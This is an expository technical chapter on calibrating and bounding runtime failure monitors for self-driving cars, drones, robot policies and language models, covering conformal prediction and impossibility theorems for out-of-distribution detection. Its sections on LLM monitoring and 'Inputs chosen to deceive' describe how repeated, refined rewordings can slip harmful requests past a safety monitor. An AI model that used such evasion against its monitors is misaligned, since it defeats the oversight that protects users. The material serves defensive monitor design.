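The same approach can be applied to perception. If the camera misses a parked van, predictions and observed costs may both look fine, because both leave out the van. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start from a separate component that detects faults, for example when the radar reports an obstacle that the camera does not. A second component generates alternative scenes that fit the evidence. The monitor then compares the cost A of the car's plan in the perceived scene with its cost B in the alternative scenes:

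$$R(p)=\Pr\big(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta\big)$$

The threshold θ is set so that the plan costs less than θ in a share p of the perceived scene's futures, with p typically between 90% and 99%. R is the probability that the plan costs more than θ in an alternative scene when it does not in the perceived one. The monitor computes a lower confidence bound on R and raises an alarm if that bound is above 90%. Suppose a car cuts in and the perception system sees it correctly, but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. A monitor of absolute risk raises an alarm because of the car, but this one does not, because the error about the cyclist hardly changes the risk.

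Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 hand-designed scenarios. They counted a scenario as harmful if it ended in a collision, which avoids any mismatch between a formula for harm and a person's judgement of it. The monitor detected dangerous scenarios about as often as a worst-case collision check, with fewer false alarms. Its first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision.

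Two details weaken the result. The alternative scenes were the true scenes with noise added, so the test shows how well the monitor judges risk once another component has worked out roughly what is there. The best results came with p = 99% and 1,000 samples, where the confidence bound as printed is always zero and could never trigger an alarm. A nonzero bound would need about 15,000 samples, so the software presumably handles the extreme costs differently, and it is unclear whether the guarantee still covers them.

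### How much the plan adds

A gridworld experiment shows more clearly why a monitor should weigh errors by their effect on the decision. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) had a planner fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, using models with errors in different places. Two of the models had almost the same total prediction error, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose errors concerned irrelevant details and 37% of the time with the one whose errors concerned the agent, key and door. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant variables. Small errors about the relevant variables did no harm as long as the planner rounded them to the correct square. Wang and colleagues knew which variables mattered because they had designed the world, but their measure still did not account for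 models that were wrong about rare but decisive events.

On real driving data, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the novelty of the camera image was almost useless for predicting whether a planner would disagree with a human driver. A monitor trained on the planner's internal representation predicted disagreement well, and one given only the car's own state, its planned path and the driving command did even better. Some of this success is fairly trivial, because planners and people disagree about heading mostly in turns, so the command alone predicted that kind of disagreement with an AUROC of 0.795. Disagreement with a human driver also isn't necessarily harmful.

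Monitors that ignore the plan are still useful where unusual movement and harm coincide. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a monitor that detects changes in the pattern of prediction errors, with guarantees on false alarms and delay. However, it can respond to errors that don't affect the plan. The detector in *Forecasting the Past* (2026) also ignores planning costs. It scores how strongly a recent movement would change the last layer of a network trained to reconstruct such movements. At a simulated junction, this score separated drives that ended in a collision from the others with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.643 for a standard autoencoder.

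Comparing costs can also miss failures, because a model can be wrong about the cost both before and after it acts. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) examines failures in a simulated cube-handling task by comparing the cost a model predicted before acting with the cost it estimated after looking again. With one model, the robot failed in about 35% of 150 episodes, and in a third of those failures the cost had not risen more than fivefold, the study's criterion for a mismatch. A better model reduced failures to 6%, but two-thirds of those showed no such rise, so a monitor that relied on a jump in cost would have missed a larger share of failures than with the first model.

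## Calibrating an early-warning monitor on recorded runs

The planner-cost monitor for self-driving cars missed far more of the hand-labelled harmful stretches than its theoretical bound suggested. An engineer with labelled recordings can use them instead of the bound to set the threshold. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, gives a rule for setting the threshold so that one of the two error rates stays below a chosen limit on new cases. The rule works with any score, including the output of an uninterpretable neural network.

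### Placing the threshold by rank

Suppose the drone company has recordings of 19 flights that ended in a crash, and notes the highest suspicion score the monitor gave during each one. The engineers set the threshold at the lowest of these 19 scores, so the monitor would have raised an alarm on all 19 flights. The chance that it misses the next flight that ends in a crash is then at most 1 in 20.

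In general, suppose there are M recorded failures. The threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score reaches it. The proof assumes only that the recorded failures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

1. Add the new failure's score to the M recorded scores and sort all M + 1 of them, breaking ties at random.
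2. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the M + 1 places.
3. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is below the k-th lowest recorded score. At most k − 1 recorded scores can then come before it, so it lies in one of the first k places.
4. Those k places have a combined probability of k/(M + 1).

$$\Pr(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{harmful})\le\frac{k}{M+1}$$

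For a miss limit of ε, the engineers choose the largest k that keeps this fraction at or below ε. Since k cannot be less than 1, a 5% limit needs at least 19 recorded failures and a 1% limit at least 99.

The calculation doesn't use successful flights, so the bound is the same whether one flight in ten is harmful or one in ten thousand. The company can also deliberately collect more failures than would occur naturally, as long as they resemble natural ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). To check that the proportion of harmful cases doesn't matter, they deleted safe cases from their recordings, and the monitor's performance did not change qualitatively.

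To limit false alarms, engineers rank the scores of recorded successes and count down from the highest to set the alarm threshold. If the alarm sounds only above the highest score from 99 successful flights, the chance of a false alarm on the next successful flight is at most 1%. Successes are much easier to collect than crashes, but this threshold doesn't limit misses, and the monitor might never raise an alarm.

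Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, bound false alarms in this way for image classifiers. For each class, they compare the new image with held-out images of that class and compute a p-value, roughly the share of those images that look at least as unusual. The detector raises an alarm only if every p-value is small, because the new image's true class is unknown. The held-out images must not come from the network's training set, because the network may respond differently to images it has learned from, and the new image would then not be exchangeable with them. Their benchmark comparison used training images, as rival methods had, so the guarantee did not apply, but they report that a held-out set gave much the same results.

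### How many failures a bound needs

The 5% limit holds on average over all sets of 19 failures the company might have recorded. The company has only one set, and its lowest score may happen to be high. If the flights are independent and no two scores are equal, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The probability that it exceeds 10% is 14%.

A company that wants more certainty about its own threshold can ask for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below ε. With the threshold still at the lowest recorded score, this requires (1 − ε)^M to be at most 0.05:

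| Limit on the miss rate | Failures needed for the average bound | Failures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Luo and colleagues overstate the difference. They argue that the stronger guarantee needs a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², and their formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives about 600 failures for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The exact calculation gives 59, about three times as many as the average bound needs. Their better reason for preferring the average bound is that it allows new cases to depend on one another, as successive moments of one drive do, provided each new case is exchangeable with the recordings.

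The numbers in the table are minimums, and a monitor calibrated on so few failures may raise many false alarms. With 19 failures, a single odd crash with a low score determines the threshold. With 100 failures, the 5% limit allows k = 5, so the four lowest scores can fall below the threshold. Luo and colleagues found about 30 failures sufficient for good results at a 5% limit. (Their version of the rule needs at least 20 because it uses a strict inequality.)

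With too few recorded failures, a monitor can keep its limit on missed failures only by raising alarms regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ranks of the scores, its false positive rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, where T is the number of recorded failures and ε is the limit. A company with nine recorded crashes and a 5% limit would get false alarms on at least half of its harmless flights.

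### Warnings for drivers and grasping robots

For their driving test, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, the prediction network from the planner-cost study. The score was the predicted distance to another road user, adjusted so that a road user straight ahead counted as closer than one equally far to the side. A case was unsafe if the true distance, adjusted the same way, fell below a limit. With recordings from Boston and Singapore, 50 to 70 unsafe cases were enough to keep the miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, within its bound. The false positive rate was well below 1%.

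Grasping was harder. Here the score was a network's predicted probability that a robot gripper would pick up an object and carry it. With a 5% limit on misses, the monitor missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. Relaxing the limit to 10% reduced false alarms to 4%.

The researchers then replaced this score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound, as the proof requires, but the monitor raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. A proven bound on misses therefore doesn't show that a score is useful.

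The bound also applies to each new failure separately, so missed failures may come in clusters. Clustering matters little to a driver who has one dangerous moment in a lifetime, but it does matter to the owner of a large fleet. Luo and colleagues found no sign of clustering in their driving data, but they had kept only one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the scenes between calibration and testing, which removed the cases most likely to fail together.

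### Keeping a fallback within reach

Catching a failure helps only if the robot can still do something safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a calibrated monitor with a controller that always keeps a fallback available. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

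Rohan Sinha and colleagues define failure as a perception error larger than the controller can tolerate. For a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, the tolerance was 7 degrees of heading and 1.3 metres of distance from the centre line. The controller can handle smaller errors, so they need no alarm. This definition follows the advice in the delivery-drone paper, which Sinha also led, to judge a model's errors by their effect on the rest of the system. Engineers have to choose the tolerance, and a wider one means fewer alarms but more cautious driving.

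At every step the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback uses only measurements that remain reliable when the camera's information is unreliable, such as speed. It must end in a *recovery set*, a set of states where the robot can stay safe without the camera, such as standing still in a field. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the fallback already computed.

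In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it could not safely land. It slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side until it could reach the far side. A second drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, came down on the road. Both had a perfect monitor, so the simulation tested only the controller.

To calibrate a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues had to deal with the fact that successive camera images are strongly correlated. They take only one score from each recorded run with a failure, at the first moment when the perception error exceeds the tolerance. If the runs are independent, so are these scores. An alarm at that moment or earlier is soon enough for the fallback to work. The probability of a miss is then at most

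$$\delta+\frac{1}{M+1}+\text{TV}(P,P')$$

where δ is the engineers' setting and M is the number of recorded failures. The first two terms are a slightly looser form of the rank bound. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the failures in use (P′) differ from those in the recordings (P). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and runs from 0 to 1.

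Sinha and colleagues reduce this distance by recording with the same controller that the aircraft will use later. Until the first failure or alarm, the aircraft then behaves as it will in use. If the mix of environments also stays the same, the TV term disappears. During recording, a supervisor program that knows the aircraft's true position keeps it safe by starting the fallback as soon as the error becomes too large.

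The perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the researchers then exposed it to other weather, including rain and snow. Their score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, but does so poorly for unfamiliar ones. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on another 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at limits as low as 5%.

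With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. If the harmful event is leaving the runway, the other stops were unnecessary, even when the perception error was too large. Sinha and colleagues leave these unnecessary stops to future work, along with their controller's inability to return to normal operation after an alarm.

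### Monitoring a language model while it writes

An answer from a language model can also be treated as a run, with its words, reasoning steps or conversational turns as the time steps. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor that can stop a wrong or harmful output before the model finishes it. After each step, a verifier, usually a separate model, estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold.

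Schirmer and colleagues define two risks. The false alarm risk is the probability that a safe output sets off an alarm at any step, and the missed detection risk is the probability that an unsafe output never sets one off. Each output counts once, however many steps it has, so additional checks don't weaken the bound the way they did for an operator who tested a robot again after every run.

Their simpler calibration procedure, conformal risk control, limits the chosen risk on average over calibration sets. For misses, it takes the lowest threshold at which

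$$\frac{j+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where n is the number of recorded unsafe outputs and j is the number of them that the monitor would miss. This is the rank rule with k = j + 1. A stricter procedure uses an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds for all but a small share of calibration sets. To limit false alarms instead, both procedures use the safe outputs and take the highest threshold that keeps within the limit.

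The researchers tested the monitor on three datasets:

- In MATH, a set of mathematical problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier rated each reasoning step, and "unsafe" meant that the final answer was wrong.
- Anthropic's red-teaming data consist of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. The verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.
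- FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its verifier had been trained to detect harmful text word by word.

Both procedures kept false alarms within their limits on all three datasets. The share of unsafe outputs they caught depended mainly on the verifier, and was close to 100% on FineHarm but below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics verifier with a score that takes less compute, the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words. At a false alarm limit of around 30%, the monitors caught about half of the wrong solutions with this score and more than 90% with the verifier.

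The comparison with e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor, is less clear. E-valuator learns how the scores of correct and incorrect outputs differ at each step, and accumulates evidence much as the gambler described earlier accumulates wealth. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at the two strictest settings. On MATH, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions overall, while the simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. But Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches mostly obvious errors will look fast.

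Schirmer and colleagues tested the bound on misses only on MATH, where it held. Strict limits on misses caused many false alarms, more for Claude than for Mistral. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that share cannot raise the false positive rate by itself. Claude's errors may be harder to spot. It also makes fewer of them, which leaves fewer failures for calibration and can force a more cautious threshold.

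### Monitors for learned robot policies

Monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models differ in what they score and in the recordings they need. SAFE trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. A conformal threshold on such a score can bound the rate of missed failures if engineers calibrate it on failed runs, or the rate of false alarms if they calibrate it on successful ones. FIPER combines measures of how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its next actions are. It uses only successful runs, so its threshold can bound only the rate of false alarms.

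Progress Probes, which Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, developed, also need only successes. A linear formula estimates from the policy's activations what fraction of the task remains, and the monitor compares this with the fraction that should remain at time t:

$$\text{score}=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here ζ̂ₜ is the estimate and μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If demonstrations take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the robot's activations indicate that 60% remains at that point, the score is 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold based on held-out successful demonstrations.

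Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of which had failed. When scored on whole runs, the progress probe separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.930 and 0.923 for the two versions of SAFE. FIPER's observation score reached 0.874 and its action score 0.793. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the successful runs, the probe caught 19% of the failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. The two versions of SAFE caught 77% and 72% by the end. The probe is fast, though, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per check.

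Results on a real robot arm varied by task. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe had the best average AUROC over six tasks, at 0.78. But the six scores they list for the probe average 0.72, and those for a rival monitor, FAIL-Detect, average 0.76. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, which is worse than guessing. A spill takes up little of the image and may hardly change the activations.

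A progress score may also miss failures in which the robot carries out the wrong task. In an earlier paper, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, while keeping the images the same. The probe's estimate hardly changed, so a robot that smoothly puts the wrong fruit on the plate could appear to be making normal progress. Retraining the probe on altered instructions made it respond to them, but it then estimated progress much less accurately.

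The calibration data for the threshold are also doubtful. In the real-robot experiment, the successful demonstrations came from the set used to fine-tune the policy. As with Haroush and colleagues' training images, the policy may respond differently to these demonstrations than to its own runs. Even the 5% in the simulation was measured on the tested runs and is not guaranteed for new ones. To get a conformal bound on false alarms, an engineer would have to record successful runs of the finished policy and rank the highest score from each.

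### Reading a small test

Sometimes a monitor's settings are already fixed and a team only wants to know its error rates. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested such a monitor, FAME, on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. FAME checks a written rule instead of thresholding a learned score. The rule requires the detector to recognise any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames.

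In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed to meet the safety requirement 31 times. FAME caught 29 of these failures, so its observed miss rate was 6.5%. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 21%. Even at a true rate of 21%, about one in 40 tests with 31 failures would produce two or fewer misses.

FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. As Yang and Wang point out, this does not show that the rate is zero. The highest rate p within the same kind of interval satisfies

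$$(1-p)^{100}=0.025$$

which gives 3.6%. That would be a lot of false alarms on the road. If one stretch of driving in 1,000 were harmful, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false.

A larger test would narrow both intervals. To bring the upper end for misses below 5%, FAME would have to catch 72 failures out of 72. But the intervals would still apply only to the kind of scenario tested. The 100 runs without false alarms had clear visibility, and Yang and Wang give no false alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement. False alarms seem more likely in those runs, because a detector's confidence can drop in fog without becoming dangerously low.

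In both misses, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of how often this happens, but catching such mislabelling requires a different rule, which Yang and Wang propose adding.

### When use differs from the recordings

Conformal bounds depend on new failures resembling the recorded ones. Suppose a tenth of the drone company's recorded crashes happened in fog. The monitor misses half of the crashes in fog and catches all crashes in other conditions, so its miss rate is 5%. If fog accounts for half of the crashes in autumn, the miss rate rises to 25%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

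The bound by Sinha and colleagues allows for this, but it becomes much looser. Fog's share has risen from 10% to 50%, so the total variation distance can be as large as 0.4, which raises the limit from 5% to 45%. The company would also have to know the distance, which Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions. The distance term is useful mainly as a warning that the original 5% limit no longer applies.

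Weather is only one possible cause of a change in scores. Retraining a policy changes its activations and therefore its scores, and replacing a verifier changes the scores too. With a language-model monitor, people may also look for harmful requests that the verifier rates as safe, and the most important failures they find will be the least like the recorded ones.

The most direct repair is to record new failures and recalibrate. This can take fairly few runs. In the aircraft study, 100 new runs were enough to calibrate the monitor for a perception network that had needed 40,000 training images. Recalibration is much slower for a system that rarely fails. At one failure in 1,000 runs, collecting 19 failures would take about 19,000 runs, so engineers may have to provoke or simulate failures and then check whether those resemble real ones.

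If the company knows which conditions are likely to vary, it can set a separate threshold for each. With at least 19 failures in fog and another 19 in clear air, the 5% limit holds in both, even if the amount of fog changes. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar for driving in rain, but point out that a practical method would have to work with few recordings.

Statisticians have developed versions of conformal prediction that do not require exchangeability. One gives more weight to recordings that are more probable under the new conditions, but engineers have to estimate how much more probable they are. Another adjusts the threshold as results come in, which requires someone to find out whether each new case was harmful. Luo and colleagues leave the use of these methods on robots to future work. Sinha and colleagues say that existing versions do not cover repeated, correlated checks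 within a single run.

A company that cannot tell when conditions have changed can run one of the earlier tests for a rise in average cost alongside its monitor, and recalibrate the monitor when the test raises an alarm. However, the alarm would come only after several bad flights.

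## Why a bound on missed harms is hard to state

The conformal bounds on misses hold only if new failures resemble the recorded ones. A drone company would prefer a bound that covers every kind of failure, including unrecorded kinds. No useful monitor can have such a bound without an assumption about what harm looks like.

A monitor's *silent set* is the set of inputs for which it raises no alarm. If some of these inputs would lead to harm, all the harmful inputs the drone meets next month might come from this set, and the monitor would miss every one. For example, a monitor that checks camera images will normally raise no alarm for open sky. If the company starts delivering to a district of mirrored office towers, the dangerous images may be reflections of open sky, and the monitor's false negative rate there could be 100%, even if it caught every crash in the company's recordings.

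Let S be the silent set and Q the distribution of harmful inputs, so that the false negative rate is Q(S). If Q can be any distribution of harmful inputs, the highest possible rate is

$$\sup_Q\,Q(S)=1\quad\text{whenever } S \text{ contains a harmful input}$$

The monitor could avoid this by flagging every input that might conceivably do harm, but then it would have to flag even open sky. Random alarms hardly help, because a monitor that also flags a random 5% of the inputs in S can still miss 95% of the harmful ones.

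A bound on false alarms requires only harmless inputs, which the company collects every day. The threshold based on 99 successful flights limits false alarms to 1%, and the company can set it without predicting what a crash would look like. If harmless conditions change, the company can record more flights.

### Perfect knowledge of normal inputs

A detector can miss anomalies even when it uses the exact distribution of normal inputs rather than an estimate. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild condition, for any score such a detector uses, there are other distributions on which it does no better than chance. On those distributions, its detection rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold.

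The proof relies on many different inputs getting the same score, which happens because a score reduces each input to a single number. Suppose the normal inputs are points in a round, bell-shaped cloud, and the score is the density of the cloud, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Rotating every point around the centre until it lies due east turns the cloud into a single ray. Each point keeps its distance from the centre, so every score occurs exactly as often as before. A monitor that has to judge one input at a time cannot detect this change, though anyone who saw all the points together would notice it.

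The silent-set argument gives a detection rate of zero, which is lower than the ray gives. But it requires choosing the harmful inputs to suit one particular threshold, while the ray works against every threshold at once.

Every point on the ray is also possible under the normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the usual test sets overlap in this way, since nobody would expect to get a picture of a house number by sampling from a collection of animals and vehicles, however many samples they took. When the normal and anomalous distributions do not overlap, a perfect detector exists in principle, and the difficulty is finding it.

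### Learning from harmless data alone

Learning theorists study this with pairs of distributions, one for in-distribution inputs and one for OOD inputs. They call each pair a *domain*. The algorithm receives samples from the first distribution only, and must perform well on every domain in some collection. The theorems apply to any two distributions, so one can also read them as being about harmless and harmful inputs. In the simplest version, the algorithm has to keep this risk low, where α is the share of inputs that are harmful:

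$$R=(1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}+\alpha\,\text{FNR}$$

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can reliably approach the lowest possible risk if the collection contains every domain. The difficulty arises when harmless and harmful inputs overlap. Suppose a plain grey image can show either a distant fog bank or a nearby wall. The monitor should raise an alarm for grey images only if walls are common, but recordings of harmless flights contain no information about how common walls are.

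Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that applies even without overlap. It covers algorithms that choose from a class of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can sort into "alarm" and "silence" in every possible way. The theorem also requires that, for every input, at least one rule in the class flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning to succeed, and typical neural networks have one. Similar theorems hold for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from choosing a threshold.

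Fang and colleagues' positive results need stronger conditions. One covers problems with finitely many possible inputs, if the class of rules is large enough. Digital images technically qualify, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so an algorithm that memorised harmless images would see only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Another result covers a finite number of harmless distributions. In that case, learning is possible exactly when each harmless distribution has a single rule that is nearly optimal against all the harmful distributions that might accompany it. Engineers therefore have to restrict the possible harms until one rule can deal with all of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

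### What a minimum distance or a smooth density adds

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) drops the restriction on the class of rules and distinguishes two kinds of success. In both, the algorithm must get within ε of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

- Detection is *uniformly learnable* if one number of samples, N(ε, δ), is enough for every domain in the collection. The drone company could then say in advance how many flights to record.
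- It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the algorithm always stops eventually with a good enough rule, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the domain. The company would have to keep recording until the algorithm stopped, and could not budget for it.

They first prove that even the second kind of success is impossible if the only assumption is that harmless and harmful inputs don't overlap. Their proof uses a single reading between 0 and 1, such as the speed of a drone's motor. In one possible world, harmless flights use all speeds equally often. In other worlds, harmless flights avoid a very narrow band of speeds, and every harmful flight has the same speed *y* inside that band, perhaps because that speed makes the frame resonate.

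1. After M recorded flights, the algorithm stops. If the band has width *w*, the chance that M flights from the first world all fall outside it is at least 1 − M*w*. For a narrow band this is almost 1, so the recordings don't reveal which world the drone is in.
2. Suppose the algorithm keeps its expected risk at or below λ in every world. In the world where *y* is harmful, its monitor can then be silent at *y* with a probability of at most about λ/α.
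3. Since *y* could be almost any speed, this limit applies across the whole range. In the first world, where all these speeds are harmless, the monitor's false positive rate is therefore at least about 1 − λ/α.
4. The risk in the first world is then at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This can be no more than λ only if λ is at least α(1 − α).

If one input in ten is harmful, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below 9%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%, so learning from harmless data can guarantee almost no improvement.

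The table below gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results under stronger assumptions. The *support* of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can fall.

| Assumption about harmless and harmful inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Their supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Their supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the harmless support has a known maximum width |
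| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the harmless support has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the harmless support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, the harmless support is convex, and harmless inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

A "no" means that no algorithm works for all domains that meet the assumption, although one may work for a smaller collection.

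The positive results build on one cautious procedure, in which the monitor stays silent about an input only if that input is harmless in every domain that fits both the recordings and the assumption. If the assumption is true, the monitor never misses a harmful input, but it can raise false alarms. If the assumption is only that the supports don't overlap, the monitor can stay silent only about exact repeats of recorded inputs. If the assumption also sets a minimum distance τ between the supports, the monitor can stay silent about everything within τ of a recorded input, which covers more inputs as the company records more flights.

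Smoothness works in a similar way. Suppose the density of harmless motor speeds is usually 1 and changes by at most 10 per unit of speed. The density can then fall from 1 to 0 only over at least 0.1 units of speed, so every harmful speed lies in a band at least 0.2 units wide where harmless flights are scarcer than usual. Enough recordings will reveal that band. If the harmful density is smooth instead, harmful inputs cannot be concentrated near a recorded harmless one, and the monitor can raise no alarm in a small region around each recording at little risk.

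If the harmless inputs form a convex region, then every input on the straight line between two harmless ones is also harmless. The resonating drone breaks this assumption, because its dangerous speed lies between two safe ones. Even when the assumption holds, most harmless inputs might lie on the region's curved edge, in which case the area spanned by a finite number of recordings covers hardly any of them. Requiring the harmless inputs to have a density rules this out.

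A learnable problem can still require an impractical number of samples. The proof for the distance assumption divides the harmless region into small cubes and requires enough samples to reach all those that matter. If the region is at most ten times as wide as τ, and ε and δ are both 5%, this takes about 2,400 samples for one reading, 155,000 for two and 10²¹ for ten. Fewer samples may be enough, but a camera image has far more than ten readings.

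The assumptions also concern harmful inputs, so no amount of harmless data can confirm them. A drone can record millions of safe motor speeds without showing that the nearest dangerous one is at least τ away. An engineer has to justify this distance using physics or tests.

Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic about practice. Their theorems concern the worst domain in a collection, as if an opponent had chosen it, but benchmarks have no opponent. They suggest that average-case analysis might give better results. Detectors work on many benchmarks, which is consistent with the theorems. The theorems only rule out turning a good benchmark result into a bound for inputs that the benchmark didn't represent.

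### When knowing the decision helps

Task-driven detection shrinks the set of inputs the monitor has to catch, so the silent set can be larger, which means fewer false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri mention a similar idea as future work. They point out that a classifier may handle some foreign inputs easily, such as those far from any class boundary, and that a loss that accounted for this might make detection easier.

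But a smaller target doesn't remove the silent-set argument. The monitor still has to be silent on some inputs, and the argument applies if any of them might have a high cost. Whether a bound is possible depends on what the engineer knows about the cost.

A bound is easiest to state when the monitor can calculate the harm. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops within 12 metres. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a rangefinder shows an obstacle less than 12 metres ahead never stays silent on a harmful input, so its miss rate is zero for every distribution of obstacles. This assumes that the rangefinder and brakes work and that the obstacles stand still.

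In other cases, the engineer doesn't know the cost everywhere but knows that it changes gradually. Suppose the drone strayed 0.5 metres from its path in a wind of 6 metres per second, straying more than 1 metre is harmful, and each extra metre per second of wind adds at most 0.2 metres. The monitor can then safely be silent up to 8.5 metres per second. In general, if the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and a recorded input *xᵢ* had the cost c(*xᵢ*), every input with a cost above the limit c* is further from *xᵢ* than

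$$\frac{c^*-c(x_i)}{L}$$

This gives the engineer a safe distance around each recording, much like τ.

Neither approach works for the motor with an unknown resonance. The motor does little harm at every recorded speed but far more at a speed nobody has tried. Defining harm as "the drone crashes" instead of "the speed is unusual" makes the alarms more useful, but the monitor still can't identify the dangerous speed in advance.

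Once the drone has flown, its cost is known. A test on observed costs, such as the one that detected the bowls, avoids the silent-set argument because it is silent only when the average cost is low. Harmful conditions raise the expected cost by definition, so they can't stay hidden for long, whatever their inputs look like. If Cₙₑw is the expected cost under the new conditions, and the test raises an alarm when the average cost of *n* independent runs exceeds U + γ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

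$$\Pr(\text{no alarm})\le e^{-2n(C_{\text{new}}-U-\gamma)^2}\quad\text{if } C_{\text{new}}>U+\gamma$$

With U = 0.1, 100 runs and the 4% allowance for chance used earlier, γ is about 0.13. The probability that the test misses a rise in the failure rate to 40% is then at most 0.3%. This bound requires no assumptions about the inputs, but about 40 runs will have failed by the time the alarm comes, which may be acceptable for a robot arm that drops plastic mugs but not for a drone that crashes.

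The planner-cost monitor for self-driving cars lies between these cases. It applies a known cost function to positions that the car has already observed, often before a collision, so it won't miss an unfamiliar type of vehicle just because the vehicle looks normal to the prediction network. It can still miss a van that the camera didn't detect.

### Inputs chosen to deceive

An attacker may deliberately search for harmful inputs that a monitor misses, whereas naturally occurring inputs are not chosen to evade it. Suppose a monitor on a language model misses 1% of harmful requests, and a user tries 300 wordings of the same request. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will. A user who sees which attempts fail can improve these odds by changing the ones that come closest to getting through.

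The worst-case view in the learnability theorems is therefore realistic here. Recorded attacks are also poor calibration data, because attackers give up methods that the monitor catches. But the operator can limit the number of attempts. Blocking users after five attempts lowers the chance in this example to about 5% without improving the monitor.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

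Many monitors read the internal representation of the network they supervise. Such a monitor cannot distinguish two inputs that the network represents identically. For example, a drone's vision network that has never learned to detect thin wires may represent a sky with a wire exactly as it represents an empty sky. The network then misses the wire, and the monitor raises no alarm for the same reason.

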